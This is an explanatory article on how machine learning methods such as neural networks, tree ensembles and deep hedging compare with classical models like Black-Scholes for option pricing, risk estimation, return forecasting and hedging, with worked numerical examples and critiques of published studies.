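# Artificial intelligence in option pricing, risk estimation and stock forecasting, and how far it can be relied on

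## What do pricing, risk and forecasting models do, and how are they tested?

Banks, funds and market makers use mathematical models to price options, estimate how much a portfolio could lose, and forecast stock returns. Each task has its conventional models, some of them half a century old. Machine learning is a newer alternative, though researchers were training neural networks on option prices in the early 1990s. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018) is a large comparison of forecasting methods on US stocks. It uses the term "machine learning" for flexible statistical models with many parameters, together with techniques that limit overfitting (fitting chance patterns in past data that do not recur) and algorithms that search efficiently among many candidate models.

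### What an option is worth

An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to trade an asset at a fixed price, called the strike price, on or before a set date. A call is an option to buy, and a put is an option to sell. European options can be exercised only on the final date, while American options can be exercised on any day up to and including it. *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, attributes the spread of options to investors and firms willing to pay others to take on unwanted risks from the assets they hold.

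Take a European call with a strike of 100 on an asset that trades at 100 today, with three months left. If the asset ends at 110, the holder buys at 100 and gains 10. If it ends at 95, the holder lets the option lapse and has lost only what it cost. The difficulty is to say what the contract should cost now. Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, gave the answer that still serves as the benchmark model. For an asset that pays no dividends, the call price is

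C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)·T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

where S is the asset price, K the strike, T the time left in years, r the interest rate and σ the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the asset's returns over a year. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes the calculation in words as the expected share value minus the expected cost of exercising. With a volatility of 20% and an interest rate of zero, d₁ is 0.05 and d₂ is −0.05. The two terms come to 51.994 and 48.006, and the call is worth about 3.99.

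The formula does not include the asset's expected return. A bank that sells the call can hedge its risk by holding some of the asset, whichever way it thinks the price will go, and the cost of maintaining this hedge determines the option's price. The amount to hold is the option's delta, its sensitivity to the asset price, which for this call equals N(d₁), or about 0.52. If the asset rises from 100 to 101, the call gains about 0.54 and the 0.52 units of the asset gain 0.52. The shortfall grows with the size of the move, so the bank must keep adjusting its holding as the price changes.

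Under Black and Scholes's assumptions, continuous adjustment removes the risk completely. They assumed that the asset price moves without jumps, that its volatility never changes, and that the interest rate is constant and known. They also assumed that anyone can trade at any moment, in any amount, without cost, and can borrow and sell short freely. Real markets violate all of these assumptions to some degree, most visibly constant volatility. Four of the formula's five inputs can be read from a screen or a contract, but the volatility is a guess about the future. Traders therefore often solve for the volatility at which the formula gives the market price, which they call the implied volatility. If the example call trades at 4.98, its implied volatility is 25%. If the model were exactly right, every option on the same asset would have the same implied volatility. In practice it varies with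 strike and maturity, and traders plot it as an implied volatility surface.

### How much a portfolio could lose

Risk models also start from volatility, usually measured from past prices. To calculate a day's realized volatility, analysts square the return over each short interval, such as five minutes, add up the squares and take the square root. This measures how much the asset's price moved. Implied volatility instead reflects what option buyers will pay for protection over the coming months. The two often differ, and a forecaster may use either to predict the other.

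A bank turns a volatility forecast into a possible loss with one of two measures. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only a stated share of the time, such as on 1% of days. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss on those days. Suppose a fund's holding of the asset from the option example is worth 100. A yearly volatility of 20% is about 1.26% a day, and if daily returns followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the one-day VaR at the 1% level would be about 2.93 and the ES about 3.36. Financial returns have heavier tails than the normal distribution, as Gu and colleagues note, so the true figures are probably larger. The difference is probably greater for ES, because it depends on the size of the losses beyond VaR.

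A bank can't observe the true VaR for a given day, so it tests its model by counting breaches. Over 250 trading days, a correct 1% model should produce two or three breaches, which is very little evidence. A correct model will have five or more breaches in about 11% of years by chance, and a model whose real breach rate is 2% will have four or fewer in about 44% of years. Testing ES is even harder because it means judging an average over those same few days.

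### The learning methods

Penalised regression is the closest of the methods to conventional statistics. An ordinary regression picks the coefficients that minimise squared error on the data at hand. With many predictors, it fits noise as readily as real patterns, a problem that *Forecasting* (2020) describes as growing with the number of predictors. Penalised regression adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which worsens the fit to past data in the hope of improving the forecasts. Gu and colleagues use a version called the elastic net, which minimises the squared error plus λ(1−ρ)·Σ|θ| + ½λρ·Σθ², where the θ are the coefficients and a larger λ means a heavier penalty. At ρ = 0 (the lasso) many coefficients drop to exactly zero, and at ρ = 1 (ridge regression) they all shrink towards zero without reaching it.

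Tree ensembles can capture nonlinear effects and interactions between predictors. A regression tree sorts observations into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the tree puts larger companies in one group and divides the smaller ones by their ratio of book value to market value. It forecasts each stock's return as the average past return of its group. Because the second split applies only to smaller companies, the tree captures an interaction between size and valuation that no one had to specify beforehand. Single trees overfit badly, so practitioners combine many. A random forest grows each tree on a different random resample of the data, considers a random subset of predictors at each split, and averages the trees' forecasts. Boosting builds very small trees in sequence, fits each to the errors left by the previous trees, and adds only a fraction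 of each correction.

In a neural network, the inputs pass through one or more hidden layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Without any hidden layer, the network is a linear regression. A network with four inputs and one hidden layer of five units has 31 parameters. The three-layer network that Gu and colleagues apply to stocks has 920 inputs, hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, and about 30,000 parameters. Training adjusts the parameters in steps that reduce the error. Researchers usually stop training before the fit to the training data is as good as it could be. They also average several networks that started from different random values, because a single run can produce a rather different forecast.

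Reinforcement learning suits problems where one decision affects the next, such as hedging an option over three months. A program observes a state (the asset price, the time left, the current holding), chooses an action (how much to hold now) and receives a reward, which might be minus the sum of the hedging error and trading costs. Over many simulated price paths, it adjusts its choices towards those that earn the highest total reward. This method can include trading costs, which Black and Scholes assumed to be zero, but the result depends on how realistic the simulated paths are and how the designer defined the reward.

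Genetic programming searches for a formula or trading rule instead of tuning the parameters of a fixed one. It starts with a set of candidates built from pieces such as prices, moving averages, arithmetic and comparisons. It then repeatedly selects the candidates that perform best and randomly changes and recombines them to make new ones. The result can be short enough for a person to read, unlike most neural networks. However, the search tries so many rules on the same past data that some will fit it by luck.

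### Testing on later data

All these methods can fit past data almost as closely as the user likes, so a close fit is not evidence of skill. The usual safeguard is to split the data by date into three periods. Gu and colleagues first estimated their models on training data from 1957 to 1974. To choose settings such as the penalty λ or the number of trees, they fitted each candidate on the training data and kept the one with the smallest error on validation data from 1975 to 1986. Because the validation data influenced that choice, a model's performance on them also overstates its accuracy. Only the test data, from 1987 to 2016, provide an out-of-sample test. The researchers refitted the models once a year over the test period, as an investor would, each time adding a year to the training data and moving the validation window forward.

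Chronological order matters because a random shuffle would let a model train on 2009 and then "predict" 2008. Kelly and Xiu (2023), in *Financial Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, add that researchers often leave a gap between training and validation data, so that conditions that persist from one month to the next do not carry information between the two sets. A company's December accounts are not public in December, so a test that uses them then suffers from look-ahead bias. Gu and colleagues therefore held back quarterly figures for at least four months and annual ones for at least six. Careful dating does not prevent misleading results if researchers keep trying models on the same test years until one works. This habit accounts for much of the gap between a backtest (a simulation of a strategy on past data) and real trading.

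For return forecasts, the standard score is the out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared errors of a benchmark forecast)

A score of 0.5% means the model's squared error was half a percent lower than the benchmark's, and a negative score means it was higher. In the test by Gu and colleagues, an ordinary regression on all 920 predictors had a monthly score of −3.46%, and the elastic net raised it to 0.11%.

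The choice of benchmark deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because two R² figures are comparable only if they share a benchmark. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, measured forecasts of the whole US market against its average past return, with data going back to 1871. For single stocks that average is so erratic that Gu and colleagues measured against a forecast of zero instead. A simple regression on three company characteristics has a monthly R² of 0.16% against zero and 3.74% against each stock's historical average. The length of history also matters. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) computes the market's average over the same window that trains the model, which in some tests is only 12 months, and a 12-month average is a much noisier benchmark than one that covers a century.

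Investors care more about profit than squared error, so studies also report the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that excess return. An asset that earns 8% a year above the risk-free rate with a volatility of 20% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.40. Analysts convert a monthly ratio to a yearly one by multiplying by the square root of 12, which assumes that monthly returns are independent. The estimate is rough even with 30 years of monthly returns, when a yearly ratio near 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.18.

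### What a small R² is worth

An R² of 0.5% looks like failure. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07 between forecast and outcome. Campbell and Thompson showed why it can still be worth having. Suppose next month's return above the risk-free rate is the sum of a constant average μ, a predictable part x that varies around zero, and an unpredictable shock. An investor who cannot observe x always holds the same amount. One who can observe it holds more when x is high and less when it is low, and treats only the shock as risk. From month to month, the squared Sharpe ratio that the informed investor faces averages (μ² + variance of x) / (variance of the shock). Dividing top and bottom by the total variance of returns gives

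new squared Sharpe ratio = (old squared Sharpe ratio + R²) / (1 − R²)

with every term at the same frequency. Campbell and Thompson stated the result in terms of average return, and Gu and colleagues restated it as a Sharpe ratio. For the asset with a yearly ratio of 0.40, the monthly ratio is 0.115 and its square is 0.0133. Adding a monthly R² of 0.005 and dividing by 0.995 gives 0.0184, whose square root is 0.136, or about 0.47 a year. At an unchanged volatility of 20%, that is roughly 9.4% above the risk-free rate instead of 8%.

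A forecast with a small R² can raise an investor's returns by a large proportion because the squared Sharpe ratio of stocks is also small. In Campbell and Thompson's data, which start in 1871, the squared monthly Sharpe ratio of US stocks was 1.2%. A forecast based on the ratio of ten-year average earnings to price had an out-of-sample R² of 0.43%, about a third as much. In theory, using this forecast increases the average return an investor earns above the risk-free rate by 36%, or 1.7 percentage points a year for someone with moderate risk aversion.

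I would not take that figure as a promise, and neither did they.

Part of the extra return compensates for extra risk, since the informed investor sometimes borrows heavily to buy stocks. When Campbell and Thompson capped the position at 150% of wealth and subtracted a penalty for the added risk, gains of around half a percentage point a year were common, before trading costs. The formula also assumes that the investor knows how strongly x predicts returns, but that strength is an estimate and may fade. The same formula gives reason to doubt a high reported R². A monthly R² of 5% would more than double the Sharpe ratio in the example, and Campbell and Thompson regard such regressions as "too profitable to believe".

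### Why option prices are easier to learn than returns

The asset with a Sharpe ratio of 0.40 earns on average 0.67% a month above the risk-free rate, while its monthly volatility is 5.8%, nearly nine times as much. That much noise makes it hard for a model to learn the average return, let alone how it changes. *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (2026) describes the ratio of signal to noise in daily returns as exceptionally low. Kelly and Xiu give reasons to expect this to last. Traders remove patterns by competing to exploit them, so most of what still moves prices is news that nobody could foresee. Data are scarce, because a market produces only twelve monthly returns a year and experiments cannot produce more. Markets also change as investors learn and rules shift, so a relation that held in the training years may no longer hold in the test years.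 To address this last problem, *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) calculates how heavy a penalty a regression needs to beat a forecast of zero even when the signal is far weaker in the test data than in the training data.

Option pricing can be very different from stock forecasting, because a computer can produce as many correct examples as the network needs. Once someone has chosen a pricing model, the price is a fixed function of a few inputs. In *Pricing options and computing implied volatilities using neural networks*, Liu, Oosterlee and Bohte (2019) trained networks on the output of the Black-Scholes formula, of a solver for the Heston model (in which volatility itself varies at random) and of the search procedure that finds implied volatility. They wanted faster calculations, and the networks cut computing time significantly. *Deep Learning Option Pricing with Market Implied Volatility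 Surfaces* (2025) does the same for American puts and for Asian options, whose payoff depends on an average price. Neither has a simple formula, so a fast substitute for the slow calculation is useful. The test is also much cleaner than for stocks, because the network prices options from volatility surfaces not used in its training, and the researchers compare each price with a computed correct answer.

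Training prices can still contain noise. Many complicated contracts have to be priced by random simulation, which gives each price a sampling error, and *Fast, Reliable, and Error-Bounded Option Pricing with Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) links this error to the accuracy plateaus in earlier work. Networks also extrapolate poorly beyond the range of inputs in their training data. The larger limitation is that a network trained on Black-Scholes prices can at best reproduce Black-Scholes, including its assumption of constant volatility. To improve on the formula, it has to learn from prices in actual trading. That data has gaps between buying and selling quotes and stale prices for options that seldom trade, and, as with stocks, there is only one history to learn from.

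## Do neural networks price options better than Black-Scholes?

A neural network can learn option prices from the market, or learn to imitate a conventional model that is slow to compute. In *A Nonparametric Approach to Pricing and Hedging Derivative Securities Via Learning Networks*, Hutchinson, Lo and Poggio (1994) proposed using networks when nobody knows how the asset's price behaves, or when the equation for the option price has no exact solution. They did not regard networks as a substitute for the traditional formulas.

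To test feasibility, Hutchinson and colleagues first simulated Black-Scholes prices and showed that networks could recover the formula from two years of them, well enough to price and delta-hedge options outside the training data. They compared ordinary regression, two types of neural network and projection pursuit, a method that adds up curves fitted along different combinations of the inputs. They then applied the approach to options on S&P 500 futures from 1987 to 1991. According to Ruf and Wang (2019), in *Neural networks for option pricing and hedging*, a review of about 150 papers, the networks had only two inputs: the time to expiry and the ratio of asset price to strike, known as moneyness. The benchmark was Black-Scholes with the asset's past volatility, which is still the most common benchmark.

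### Learning from market prices

Later networks of this kind usually add an interest rate and an estimate of volatility to the inputs. The output is often the option price divided by the strike. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average squared gap between the network's output and the market's figure:

loss = (1/N) · Σ [f(S/K, T, r, σ) − C/K]²

where f is the network, C is the market price of the option and N is the number of quotes. The market price is usually the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer.

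One of Ruf and Wang's three main pieces of advice is to use moneyness, the ratio of the asset price to the strike, as an input. A stock index can climb to levels that never occurred in the training years, while this ratio stays in much the same range. Many pricing models also imply that doubling both the asset price and the strike doubles the option price, so using the ratio loses no information. In Ruf and Wang's experiments, networks with moneyness as an input did significantly better on new data.

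Some researchers train the network on the difference between the market price and a formula's price, so it only has to learn a correction. In about fifteen of the papers in the review, the network instead predicts implied volatility, which the Black-Scholes formula converts into a price.

### Imitating a slow model

A network meant as a fast substitute for a slow solver is trained on prices from that solver. With the Heston model, the inputs are the contract terms and five parameters: the current variance, its long-run level, how fast it returns to that level, how much it fluctuates, and its correlation with the asset price. A researcher draws many combinations of these inputs, computes each price with the solver, and trains the network to minimise the squared difference between its prices and the solver's. *Supervised Deep Neural Networks (DNNs) for Pricing/Calibration of Vanilla/Exotic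 Options* (2019) used 300,000 examples for training and 60,000 for validation. Larger networks were more accurate, but the gains shrank as size increased.

The network's design also matters. *Machine learning for option pricing* (Della Corte, Van Mieghem and colleagues, 2023) compared several designs on Black-Scholes and Heston prices. Highway networks, whose layers can pass part of their input through unchanged, gave the best combination of accuracy and training time. A simplified version of a design known as DGM gave the lowest error for implied volatility.

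Speed matters most in calibration, when a bank fits the model to the market. Nobody can observe Heston's parameters, so the bank searches for values that reproduce today's option prices, repricing every option at each step. *Deep Learning Volatility* (2019) first trains a network to learn how the model's parameters determine implied volatilities on a grid of strikes and maturities, then runs the search with the trained network in place of the model.

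In *Surface-Driven Stochastic Volatility for Commodity Options* (2026), a neural network priced each option in about 0.00019 seconds, roughly 5,000 times faster than random simulation, which would therefore take nearly a second. A calibration that prices 100 options at each of 500 steps would take about 13 hours by simulation and 9 seconds with the network. These times exclude training, and simulating a training set of 300,000 prices at the same speed would take more than three days. The network therefore saves time only if a bank uses the same model repeatedly.

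A network used as a fast substitute for a pricing model is easier to check than one trained on market prices, because the model provides a correct answer for every input. The commodity study compared its network with simulated prices kept out of training, including some for the Covid period and a La Niña episode, and the two agreed closely. If they had not, the researchers could have simulated more examples. When a network trained on market prices misses a quote, the network may be wrong, the quote may be stale, or the market may have changed, and researchers can't repeat a period such as 2008 to find out which. But a substitute can't improve on the model it imitates, so the comparison with Black-Scholes depends on networks trained on market data.

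### Recent tests on S&P 500 options

In *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices*, Brini, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) tested a very small neural network on about 7.4 million daily quotes for S&P 500 puts from 1996 to 2022. The network has six inputs (index level, strike, time to expiry, interest rate, dividend yield and forecast volatility), two hidden layers of four units each, and 53 parameters in total. The volatility forecast comes from GARCH, a standard model in which the next day's variance depends on the current variance and the size of the latest surprise in returns. They gave Black-Scholes the same forecast. They trained the network on at least three years of data, tested it on the following six months, and repeated this 48 times, each time adding the old test period to the training data.

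For out-of-the-money puts, those with a strike below the index, the network had a lower average percentage error than Black-Scholes in 36 of the 48 half-years. Its median error across the half-years was about 43%, against 71% for the formula. The network did worse than Black-Scholes in six consecutive half-years from mid-2000 to mid-2003, and in the first half of 2001 its error was 266% against the formula's 34%. It also did worse in the last half-year of the data, with an error of 64% against 41%. With the Black-Scholes price added as a seventh input, the network did worse than the formula in most of the early periods but better in every half-year from the second half of 2008 onwards.

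These percentages are large mainly because of cheap options. A put worth 10 cents that a model prices at 1 cent counts as a 90% error, while a $60 put priced at $57 counts as only 5%. Brini and colleagues chose this measure because funds buy cheap, far out-of-the-money puts as protection against crashes. Where Black-Scholes gave a price below 7.5 cents, its error was close to 100% in nearly every half-year, meaning its prices for some contracts were almost zero even though they still had a market price. A random forest did well only when its inputs included the Black-Scholes price, and without that input it often did worse than the formula. Linear regression did worst overall.

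Høverstad, Risstad and Sagen (2025), in *Transformers vs. LSTM-MLP for option pricing*, tested networks that do not need a volatility estimate. In the LSTM-MLP, an LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes past index returns in order, carrying information forward from day to day. Its output and the contract terms then go into an MLP (multilayer perceptron), an ordinary layered network that gives the price. An earlier study reported that this design beat several benchmarks on S&P 500 calls, in both pricing and trading. Høverstad and colleagues compared it with a transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to weigh all the past days against one another. They used 12.7 million quotes from January 2011 to September 2023, training each network on three years of data, validating it on the next month and pricing options in the month after that.

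The table gives the root mean squared error in dollars for some of the test years. The average option in the data cost about $362.

| Test period | Transformer | LSTM-MLP | Plain network | Black-Scholes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 (from February) | 3.82 | 4.92 | 6.64 | 19.77 |
| 2017 | 5.89 | 3.94 | 4.01 | 17.57 |
| 2018 | 10.95 | 5.60 | 11.18 | 26.33 |
| 2019 | 8.60 | 6.51 | 7.89 | 28.04 |
| 2020 | 22.51 | 23.84 | 30.32 | 64.75 |
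| 2022 | 15.72 | 13.96 | 16.00 | 85.78 |
| 2023 (to September) | 10.18 | 9.39 | 9.48 | 54.19 |
| All test months | 12.77 | 11.89 | 14.94 | 53.36 |

All three networks beat Black-Scholes by a wide margin in every year. The ranking among the networks is less certain. The transformer led in 2014, 2015 and 2020, but the researchers had chosen its settings on data from 2012 to January 2015, which overlap the first year of tests, so its lead in 2014 may partly reflect that tuning. The LSTM-MLP's settings came from the earlier study, whose data ended in 2022. In 2023, the only test period wholly after that, its advantage over the plain network was about 1%, though the period covers only nine months and the two had been almost as close in 2017. Attention may add little in calm markets, since the best transformers gave past days almost equal weight in quiet periods and focused on peaks and troughs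 only in volatile ones.

*A comparative analysis of option pricing models* (Gross, Kruger and Toerien, 2025) reports the most dramatic result. It tests Black-Scholes, a neural network and the Bachelier formula of 1900, which allows negative asset prices, on 226,170 S&P 500 call options from 2005 to 2019. With the best of five volatility estimates, the average error was $70.32 for Black-Scholes and $70.37 for Bachelier, while the network's reported error was 0.0002.

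That figure is hard to believe. The smallest price step Brini and colleagues observed in their data was 5 cents, about 270 times larger. The figure would match the network's average percentage error, 0.0186%, only if a typical option cost about $1, but the average call in the data cost $162. Perhaps the network's errors refer to rescaled prices and the formulas' errors to dollars. The error for Black-Scholes is also surprisingly large. With the index at 2,000, a one-year call with a strike of 2,000 changes by about $8 for each percentage point of volatility, so a $70 error would require a volatility estimate that was off by nearly nine points. The study is weak evidence for the size of any advantage the network has.

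### Was the comparison fair to Black-Scholes?

The error in a Black-Scholes price depends heavily on the volatility entered. In the earlier example, a call trades at 4.98, with an implied volatility of 25%. With a past volatility of 20%, the formula gives 3.99, which is 20% too low. With yesterday's implied volatility for the same option, say 24.5%, it gives 4.88, which is 2% too low.

All three recent studies based volatility on the index's past. Brini and colleagues used GARCH, and Gross and colleagues tried GARCH and averages over 5 to 100 days. The only volatility among the variables Høverstad and colleagues list is the index's realized volatility over 30 days. None of these estimates includes what option buyers currently pay for protection, or how that varies by strike. In the LSTM-MLP study, Black-Scholes priced options $23.66 too low on average, as one would expect if buyers pay for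 more volatility than the index has recently shown.

Ruf and Wang found that conclusions often depend on the choice of volatility. They cite a 2006 study by Blynski and Faseruk on S&P 100 options, in which a network beat Black-Scholes when both used historical volatility but lost when both used implied volatility. A pricing test cannot use an option's own current implied volatility, because that makes the Black-Scholes error zero by definition. Yesterday's implied volatility surface would be a legitimate and demanding alternative. Traders already carry such surfaces forward with simple rules, such as keeping the implied volatility at each strike unchanged when the index moves.

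Splitting the data at random can also make a network look more accurate than it is, because options from the same day end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose the index is at 3,000 and the training data include that day's three-month calls with strikes of 2,990 and 3,010. At a volatility of 20%, averaging those two prices gives the price of the 3,000 call to within about 7 cents, on an option worth about $120. A network can interpolate like this without learning anything useful for pricing the next day's options. Ruf and Wang warn that random splits understate the error on new data. Most of the papers they reviewed split by date, as did Brini and colleagues and Høverstad and colleagues. Gross and colleagues report a 60:20:20 split but don't say whether it was by date.

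A clean pricing test measures whether the relation between inputs and option prices has stayed the same since the training period. It does not test whether the network can forecast how the index or the option price will move next, because a network pricing an option for a day in 2022 is given that day's index level. If the network values an option at $10 and the market price is $12, the option may be too expensive or the network may be wrong. Only a trading test that includes costs can show which.

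Pricing without a current quote still has uses. Brini and colleagues want to simulate future paths of the index and calculate what a portfolio of options would be worth along each one. Simulated paths come with no option quotes from which to derive an implied volatility, so a GARCH forecast is a reasonable input for both models. A bank pricing an option today, by contrast, has current quotes for neighbouring strikes.

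Networks therefore have a good record against Black-Scholes when the formula uses volatility estimated from past prices. These studies do not show that networks beat the formula as traders use it, with a different implied volatility for each strike and maturity. More than half of the abstracts in Ruf and Wang's review emphasise good results for networks, but having many favourable papers does not make up for a weak benchmark.

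### Prices that allow a free profit

A network can have a small average error and still produce inconsistent prices. Suppose it values a three-month call at 3.99 with a strike of 100 and at 4.10 with a strike of 105. The right to buy at 105 can't be worth more than the right to buy the same asset at 100. Anyone who can trade at these prices can sell the 105 call, buy the 100 call and keep the difference of 0.11. If the asset ends below 100, both options lapse. If it ends higher, the trader gains up to 5 more. This riskless profit is called an arbitrage, and no-arbitrage conditions are rules that prevent it.

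Option prices must also be convex across strikes, meaning that the price at a middle strike cannot exceed the average of the prices at equal distances on either side. At 20% volatility, Black-Scholes values the calls with strikes of 95, 100 and 105 at 6.89, 3.99 and 2.06. If a network values the middle call at 4.60, prices still fall as the strike rises, but a trader can sell two of the 100 calls for 9.20 and buy one each of the others for 8.95. The trader keeps the 0.25 difference and receives up to 5 more if the asset ends near 100. A call on an asset without dividends must also not be worth less when it has more time left.

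Squared error does not prevent these contradictions, because it scores each option separately. Brini and colleagues describe their network's prices as arbitrage-free without any imposed conditions, but their own checks found violations. They varied the strike and the time left for 123,587 options. Allowing for small tolerances, prices moved in the right direction with the strike for 93.5% of the options, were convex for 95.1%, and rose with time for 82.9%. Most violations were tiny and occurred far from the option's actual terms. Some of the failures on time may not be errors, because a European put can lose value with more time when interest rates are positive. If the asset is nearly worthless and the interest rate is 5%, a put with a strike of 100 is worth about 95 with one year left and 90 with two, because the holder waits longer for the money.

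There are several ways to build the conditions in. The simplest adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = squared pricing error + λ · Σ [max(0, ∂C/∂K)² + max(0, −∂²C/∂K²)²]

where C is now the network's price for a call. The penalty is positive wherever that price rises with the strike K or the curve bends the wrong way, and a larger λ makes violations more costly. Researchers can apply it at strikes that have no market quotes. However, it only discourages violations, and training may accept a few in exchange for a closer fit.

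A stricter method limits the network's form. The function ln(1 + e^(a − bK)), with b positive, falls as K rises and is convex. Any sum of such functions with positive weights has both properties, so the network cannot break these rules, whatever its training data. Gross and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that networks with built-in economic rules priced options better than more general ones.

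A third approach puts networks inside a model of the asset price. The networks determine how the price may drift, fluctuate or jump, and the option price is the discounted average payoff under that process. All strikes share the same process, so their option prices are consistent with one another. *Neural Jumps for Option Pricing* (2025) compares such hybrids with a plain network on S&P 500 options. The plain network fitted the training data better than the hybrid without jumps and almost as well as the hybrid with jumps. On new data its errors were significantly higher than those of both hybrids, which suggests overfitting. Putting networks inside a price model may therefore improve accuracy as well as consistency. But consistent prices can still be inaccurate. Black-Scholes with a single volatility satisfies every no-arbitrage condition, yet it priced cheap puts at almost nothing.

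### Training in calm markets, pricing in volatile ones

In *On the Limitations of Neural Networks for Option Pricing*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, Raheja and Pochhi reported that networks trained at a volatility of 20% made significant errors at 30%. The three-month call with a strike of 100 is worth 3.99 at 20% volatility and 5.98 at 30%, so a network that still gave the 20% price at 30% volatility would be a third too low.

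Raheja and Pochhi attribute the errors to fundamental limits on what current network designs can represent, not to poor training. The training data may be a simpler explanation. If volatility is the same in every training example, the data contain no information about its effect, and no design could learn it from them. The theorems showing that networks can approximate any continuous function apply only within a bounded range of inputs.

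The results are less stark with market data, since three years of trading usually include some variation in volatility. In the tests by Høverstad and colleagues, the LSTM-MLP's error rose from 6.51 in 2019 to 23.84 in 2020, when Covid hit the markets. This was a 3.7-fold increase, against 2.3-fold for Black-Scholes, although the network remained far more accurate. One transformer, trained on data from 2013 to 2016 that included no crash, still gave more weight to unusual days when the researchers applied it to 2020. They thought this might explain the transformer's lead that year, but cautioned that the data were too limited to be sure.

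The designer of a fast substitute can simply generate training examples at 30% volatility, or at 80%. A network trained on market prices can learn from such volatility only after it has occurred in the market, and the three-year training windows in these studies drop those examples once they are three years old.

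## Do learned hedging strategies beat the classical ones?

After selling an option, a bank has to hedge it until it expires. The Black-Scholes delta hedge assumes that trading is free. In practice, trading often is expensive, but trading less often leaves the bank exposed to price moves. Deep hedging trains a neural network to balance trading costs against that exposure. Kumar (2026) points out in *Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions* that many published successes come from comparisons with a plain delta hedge that ignores costs, even though formulas that allow for costs have existed since 1985.

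### How deep hedging works

In *Deep Hedging*, Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018) proposed letting a neural network choose the hedge directly. Their method can account for trading costs, the effect of the bank's own trades on prices, and limits on liquidity or risk. In *X Hedging*, Aaslund, Berge and colleagues (2026) set out the basic calculation for a bank that sells one option and trades the underlying asset on fixed dates, such as once a day.

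On each date, the network receives a description of the current state and outputs a position δ, the amount of the asset to hold until the next date. The state can be just the asset price, or it can include the time left, the implied volatility and the current holding. At expiry, the program calculates the bank's result:

profit = p − Z + Σ δₖ·(Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ) − κ·Σ |δₖ − δₖ₋₁|·Sₖ

where p is the price the bank received for the option, Z is what it pays the option holder at expiry, Sₖ is the asset price on date k, and κ is the trading cost as a share of the value traded.

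Suppose a bank sells the three-month call with a strike of 100 for 3.99 and buys 0.52 units of the asset at 100. When the asset reaches 105, the network raises the holding to 0.75 units. The asset ends at 110. The bank pays the option holder 10, and its holding gains 2.60 before the change and 3.75 after it. If trading costs are 0.1% of the value of each trade, building up the holding and selling it at the end costs 0.16, which leaves the bank a profit of 0.18.

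The program repeats this calculation over many price paths and combines the results into a single measure of risk, which training reduces by adjusting the network's weights. Buehler and colleagues use convex risk measures, a family that includes expected shortfall. The choice of measure determines what kind of hedge the network learns. Squared error penalises an unexpected profit as heavily as a loss of the same size, while expected shortfall counts only the worst outcomes.

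When trading is costly, the current holding is an important input. If delta is 0.60, a bank that holds 0.55 should probably do nothing, but one that holds 0.20 should buy. A network that receives only market data and has no memory would give both banks the same target.

The original method also needs a new network for each portfolio and time horizon. A successor with the same main title, *Deep Hedging* (2022), handles general portfolios and covers several levels of risk aversion with one network.

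### Simulated paths or real histories

Most researchers train on simulated prices. Buehler and colleagues simulated theirs with the Heston model, and under trading costs their network did better than the hedge that would be perfect if trading were free. In *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026) also tried the method on an S&P 500 call. They trained on paths from a volatility model fitted to past returns and tested on the index's later history, where the learned hedge again beat a Black-Scholes hedge.

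Hedging networks need many price paths to train on, and a simulator can produce any number of them, including crashes that have not happened yet. When Aaslund and colleagues cut their training set from 200,000 simulated paths to 20,000, the networks' positions were often far from the benchmark hedge. But the networks learn to hedge in the simulator's market. If implied volatility responds differently to price falls in the real market, their hedges will be systematically wrong.

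Real option histories include the true relation between prices and volatility, but there is only one history, and options traded on the same day share the same price path. Colombi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mikkilä and Kanniainen in which a network trained on real data did better on intraday S&P 500 data than one trained on simulated data. Colombi and colleagues still prefer simulation, partly because it lets them check the network against a known correct answer before using it on market data.

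### Two classical rules that allow for costs

Leland's rule of 1985 keeps the Black-Scholes formula but raises the volatility:

adjusted σ = σ·√(1 + √(2/π)·k / (σ√Δt))

where k is the cost of buying and later selling, as a share of the value traded, and Δt is the time between trades in years. With a cost of 0.1% per trade (so k is 0.2%) and daily hedging, a volatility of 20% becomes 21.2%. The value of the three-month call rises from 3.99 to 4.23, but its delta only goes from 0.520 to 0.521. For this option, the rule changes what the bank should charge much more than what it should hold, and the bank still trades every day.

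Whalley and Wilmott, in *The best hedging strategy*, give a rule that reduces the number of trades. They start from an investor who weighs risk against return, and work out the best hedge when costs are small. The investor should do nothing while the holding stays within a band around delta, known as a no-trade band. If costs are proportional to the value traded, the distance from delta to either edge is

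half-width = [3·a·S·e^(−r(T−t))·Γ² / (2γ)]^(1/3)

where a is the cost of a single trade, T−t is the time left, and γ is the investor's risk aversion. Γ is the option's gamma, the rate at which delta changes as the asset price moves.

For the three-month call, gamma is 0.0398. With a cost of 0.1% and a risk aversion of 0.1, the band extends about 0.13 either side of the delta of 0.52, from about 0.39 to 0.65. A bank that starts with 0.52 units would not trade in the first few days unless the asset fell below about 97 or rose above about 103. If a jump to 105 took delta to 0.70, the bank would buy only up to the lower edge of the new band, at about 0.58. Buying up to 0.70 would cost more and remove risk that the bank is willing to bear. If each trade instead carried a fixed charge, its size would not affect the cost, so the bank should trade all the way to delta.

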